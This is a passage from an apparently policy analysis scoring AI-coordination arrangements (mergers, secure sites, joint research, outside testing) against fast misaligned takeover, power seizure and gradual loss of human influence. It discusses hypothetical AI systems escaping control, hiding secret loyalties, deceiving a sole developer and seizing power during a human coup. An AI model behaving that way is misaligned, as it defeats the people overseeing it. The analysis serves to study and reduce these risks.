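| Binding stop | 20 | 10 | −40 |
| Total, for a full merger | 100 | 25 | −60 |

Less racing scores positively in every column because, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues, race dynamics increase all kinds of risk. The benefits marked with a minus sign are those that put one project far ahead of everyone else or give one person the power to stop all the others.

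A full mark counts for all the points and a partial mark for a quarter, since most partial benefits have so far been small. Joint safety research has partial marks for racing, knowledge and resources. Against a fast takeover it scores (30 + 15 + 10) ÷ 4, or about 14. The required site scores (30 + 10 + 15 + 10) ÷ 4 for its partial marks, plus 20 for the binding stop, or about 36. Against a power seizure, joint research scores (10 + 15 + 5) ÷ 4, or 7.5. The required site scores 10 for its partial marks, minus 40 for the stop, or −30.

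| Arrangement | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of influence | Power seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merger | 100 | 25 | −60 |
| Required secure site | 36 | 14 | −30 |
| Joint safety research | 14 | 4 | 8 |
| Optional secure site | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Outside testing | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Compute for safety research | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Warnings and common standards | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The required site does best of the partial arrangements against a fast takeover and worst against a power seizure. Someone who fears both can weight each score by that danger's share of the combined risk. With these scores, the site overtakes joint research once a fast takeover makes up more than about 63 per cent of that risk. If the two penalties in the power-seizure column were half as large, the threshold would be about 44 per cent. The smaller differences further down the table mean little, because the scores are too coarse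 to separate outside testing from pooled compute.

The shares can also move in opposite directions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists several independent ways AI could cause a catastrophe and notes that solving alignment would remove only one of them. Learning that a misaligned takeover is unrealistic might make catastrophic misuse more likely, because people would trust powerful systems with more. Good news about alignment should therefore make a designer more worried about concentrated power and less keen on a required site.

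### Fast takeover and the urn

A fast takeover could start at any developer, so the least careful one matters most. Suppose four developers each have a 5 per cent chance of building a system that escapes control, and a fifth, outside every arrangement, has a 15 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 31 per cent. An arrangement that halves the risk at all four members cuts the total to 23 per cent. Halving the risk at the outsider alone cuts it to 25 per cent, about four fifths of the improvement from the other four combined. The Frontier Model Forum's warnings therefore do nothing directly about developers outside it, which may be among those that matter most.

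A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought used similar reasoning to argue for a merger. The commenter borrowed an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. The argument goes like this:

1. Building a very capable AI system is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems.
2. More projects make more draws, even if none of them is racing. With a 5 per cent chance of a bad draw, one project carries a 5 per cent risk and five carry about 23 per cent.
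3. Destroying is easier than protecting, so an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one doesn't offer much protection.
4. The world should therefore make as few draws as possible, inspect each one, and use the aligned systems for safety research before drawing again.

Racing makes this worse in two ways, because hurried developers put more bad balls in the urn and also draw more often.

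Davidson replied that one responsible laboratory might make the others safe. It could find and share an alignment method that works for much more capable systems, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training creates models that seek power, or show that safe practices can be commercially viable. He thought that closing all but one of the top five laboratories would make such evidence less likely. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors, and thought that evidence would achieve little unless a government then stopped the other projects, which would itself be a kind of centralisation. Davidson accepted that his argument might fail once AI was powerful enough to design world-ending weapons.

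Events in the summer of 2026 gave each of them some support. News of the Hugging Face breach prompted other developers to run checks, but that news came from the victim, Hugging Face. No developer has yet offered its rivals a general solution to alignment.

The draws may also not be independent, because frontier developers train their models in similar ways and a flaw in the common method could affect them all. If all the projects succeeded or failed together, the risk would be 5 per cent however many there were. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote of five gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent programs would have given. Programming errors aren't the same as misaligned goals, but the result suggests that going from one project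 to five adds less risk than the simple sum implies. It also suggests that one company's AI would be a weaker check on another's than if their flaws were independent.

Merging doesn't automatically reduce the number of draws either. A merged laboratory that trained five models in a row would draw five times, and it could draw faster with everyone's chips. Merging helps by making it possible to stop. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, the project's priorities include finding out how hard alignment is, so that the project can halt if it isn't on track. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a global project as only an indirect remedy, because its members could choose a better balance between speed and safety but would still have to decide when to restrict development and when to lift the restrictions.

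Critics of mergers add that a misaligned system in the only project would face no rival systems of similar strength. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would put fewer resources into attacking its own systems to find flaws than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily. This reply is strong if defenders usually have time to react. They wouldn't in a fast takeover, so anyone who mainly fears a fast takeover has good reason to accept most of the urn argument and to care most about which developers stay outside an arrangement.

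### Power seizure and the value of rivals

Partial consolidation has an advantage over a full merger in preventing a power seizure. Rival developers could spot and expose a secret loyalty in a competitor's model. Governments can buy AI for their armies and ministries from several suppliers, so that no one company's hidden instructions reach every system. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single all-powerful organisation would attract ruthless people and give them an edge in the internal struggle for control.

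Rivals protect against a power seizure only if they are close behind the leader. If one developer were far ahead, the others might not understand its systems well enough to find a hidden loyalty. To keep the gap small, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and perhaps to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would help against a power seizure, but every buyer of the weights would be another target for thieves and another developer able to build something dangerous, so someone who mainly fears a fast takeover would probably oppose selling them.

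Competition can also help plotters. Hadshar and Davidson note that in a fierce race, a chief executive could more easily justify skipping the checks that might catch a secret loyalty. They also describe a case in which a merger would spread power more widely. If separate American companies would otherwise get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, a slow and bureaucratic merged project might leave China strong enough to be a counterweight. They give this possibility little weight because it depends on several conditions.

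Outside testing could do more against a coup than its score suggests. Evaluators could check models for secret loyalties, which would be central to a coup but matter less in a company's commercial tests. None of OpenAI's four assessors appears to have this as a main task, although Apollo's study of whether models work against OpenAI's intentions comes close. A model loyal to OpenAI's leaders might pass that study, since it would be doing what some people at OpenAI intended.

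The dangers can also occur together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the attempt and can't easily have people supervise it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. Measures against human coups may therefore also reduce the risk of an AI takeover, a link the table's separate columns can't show.

### Gradual loss of influence

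Most pooled safety work addresses the wrong problem if the danger is that people lose their influence to AI. Warnings, joint research and tests help developers build systems that follow instructions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is "not sufficient", because people could lose their influence even if every system followed its instructions. The pressure comes from the companies, governments and individuals who choose AI over people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the remedy downstream of the developers, in how societies introduce AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

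A full merger would do little better. A single project would still sell its models, and its customers would still have reasons to replace their staff with them. A government that owned the project could fund itself from the profits and depend less on its citizens' taxes, which Kulveit and colleagues see as one way that states stop serving people. The 25 points for a merger may therefore be too high.

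The remaining benefit is time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios it critiques assume uninterrupted technological progress. A binding decision to slow down would make that assumption false, although a pause in training wouldn't stop companies from using existing models more widely.

Government institutes could become more useful if they tracked the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose: AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular culture people still create. The International Network's ten members already compare their methods for testing models, and they could also agree on how to calculate these figures. Measuring wouldn't by itself limit AI's influence. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenues and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they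 expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone loses wealth and power to countries that don't.

### How long each arrangement takes to set up

Even an arrangement that scores well is no use if the danger arrives before it starts. The Frontier Model Forum reached its information-sharing agreement 20 months after its launch in July 2023. The International Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, also about 20 months after its first joint exercise. Rules that need new laws or guidance can take as long. American agencies had apparently not replaced their guidelines on collaboration between rivals after two years.

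Agreements with a few outside assessors can be much quicker. OpenAI signed its pilot agreements about nine weeks after Altman pledged to embed evaluators, partly because it offered much less access than he had promised. The nuclear industry founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. A secure site takes the longest. The people writing the SL5 standard hope for the first sites in 2028 or 2029, and making such a site compulsory worldwide would also require a treaty.

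Forecasts of AI progress leave very different amounts of time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI system in August 2028. That is 20 months after December 2026, and the Forum needed 20 months to reach its agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected a much later date. In a spring 2026 survey, its median date for AGI was 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century, although the Institute thinks recent results show that the median expert underestimates progress.

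If the right date is about 2050, there is time for treaties and secure buildings. If it is about 2028, a sponsor should mostly improve what already exists, for example by widening the Forum's membership or giving embedded evaluators better terms. Based on the fast-takeover scores, a sponsor who could fund only one of joint research and a required site should choose the site only if its chance of opening in time was above 38 per cent. Sponsors of slow projects can also start with the parts that are useful earlier. For example, vetted staff and secure rooms would help outside testers long before a site was ready to train a frontier model.

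### Which combinations add up

Combining arrangements helps most when they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten, the same as for a single technique, if they always fail together.

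Warnings, government tests and embedded evaluators overlap because they are all ways of finding and reporting faults in models. Two testers who each miss a fifth of serious faults would together miss 4 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but 20 per cent if they used the same methods and made the same mistakes. The four developers that bought tests from Irregular all had the same weakness. A sponsor who already funds one testing body should choose a second with different tools, staff and contractors.

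Compute and model access add up well because neither achieves much alone, and secure rooms would make it safer to give outside researchers both.

Joint research also works better alongside a measure that reduces the rewards of racing, because developers might otherwise use cheaper safety to go faster.

Some measures work against each other. Publicly funding a new frontier developer undoes some of the protection that joint research gives against a fast takeover, but the new developer also adds an independent check against a power seizure.

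Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay the safety tax as one reason many different safety techniques could fail at once. A company in a close race may skip an expensive monitor, a slow test and a secure network for the same reason. A package made up only of warnings, research and voluntary tests shares that weakness. Embedded evaluators can show whether a developer is skipping its safeguards, but they need the backing of a regulator or a binding contract to make the developer use them.
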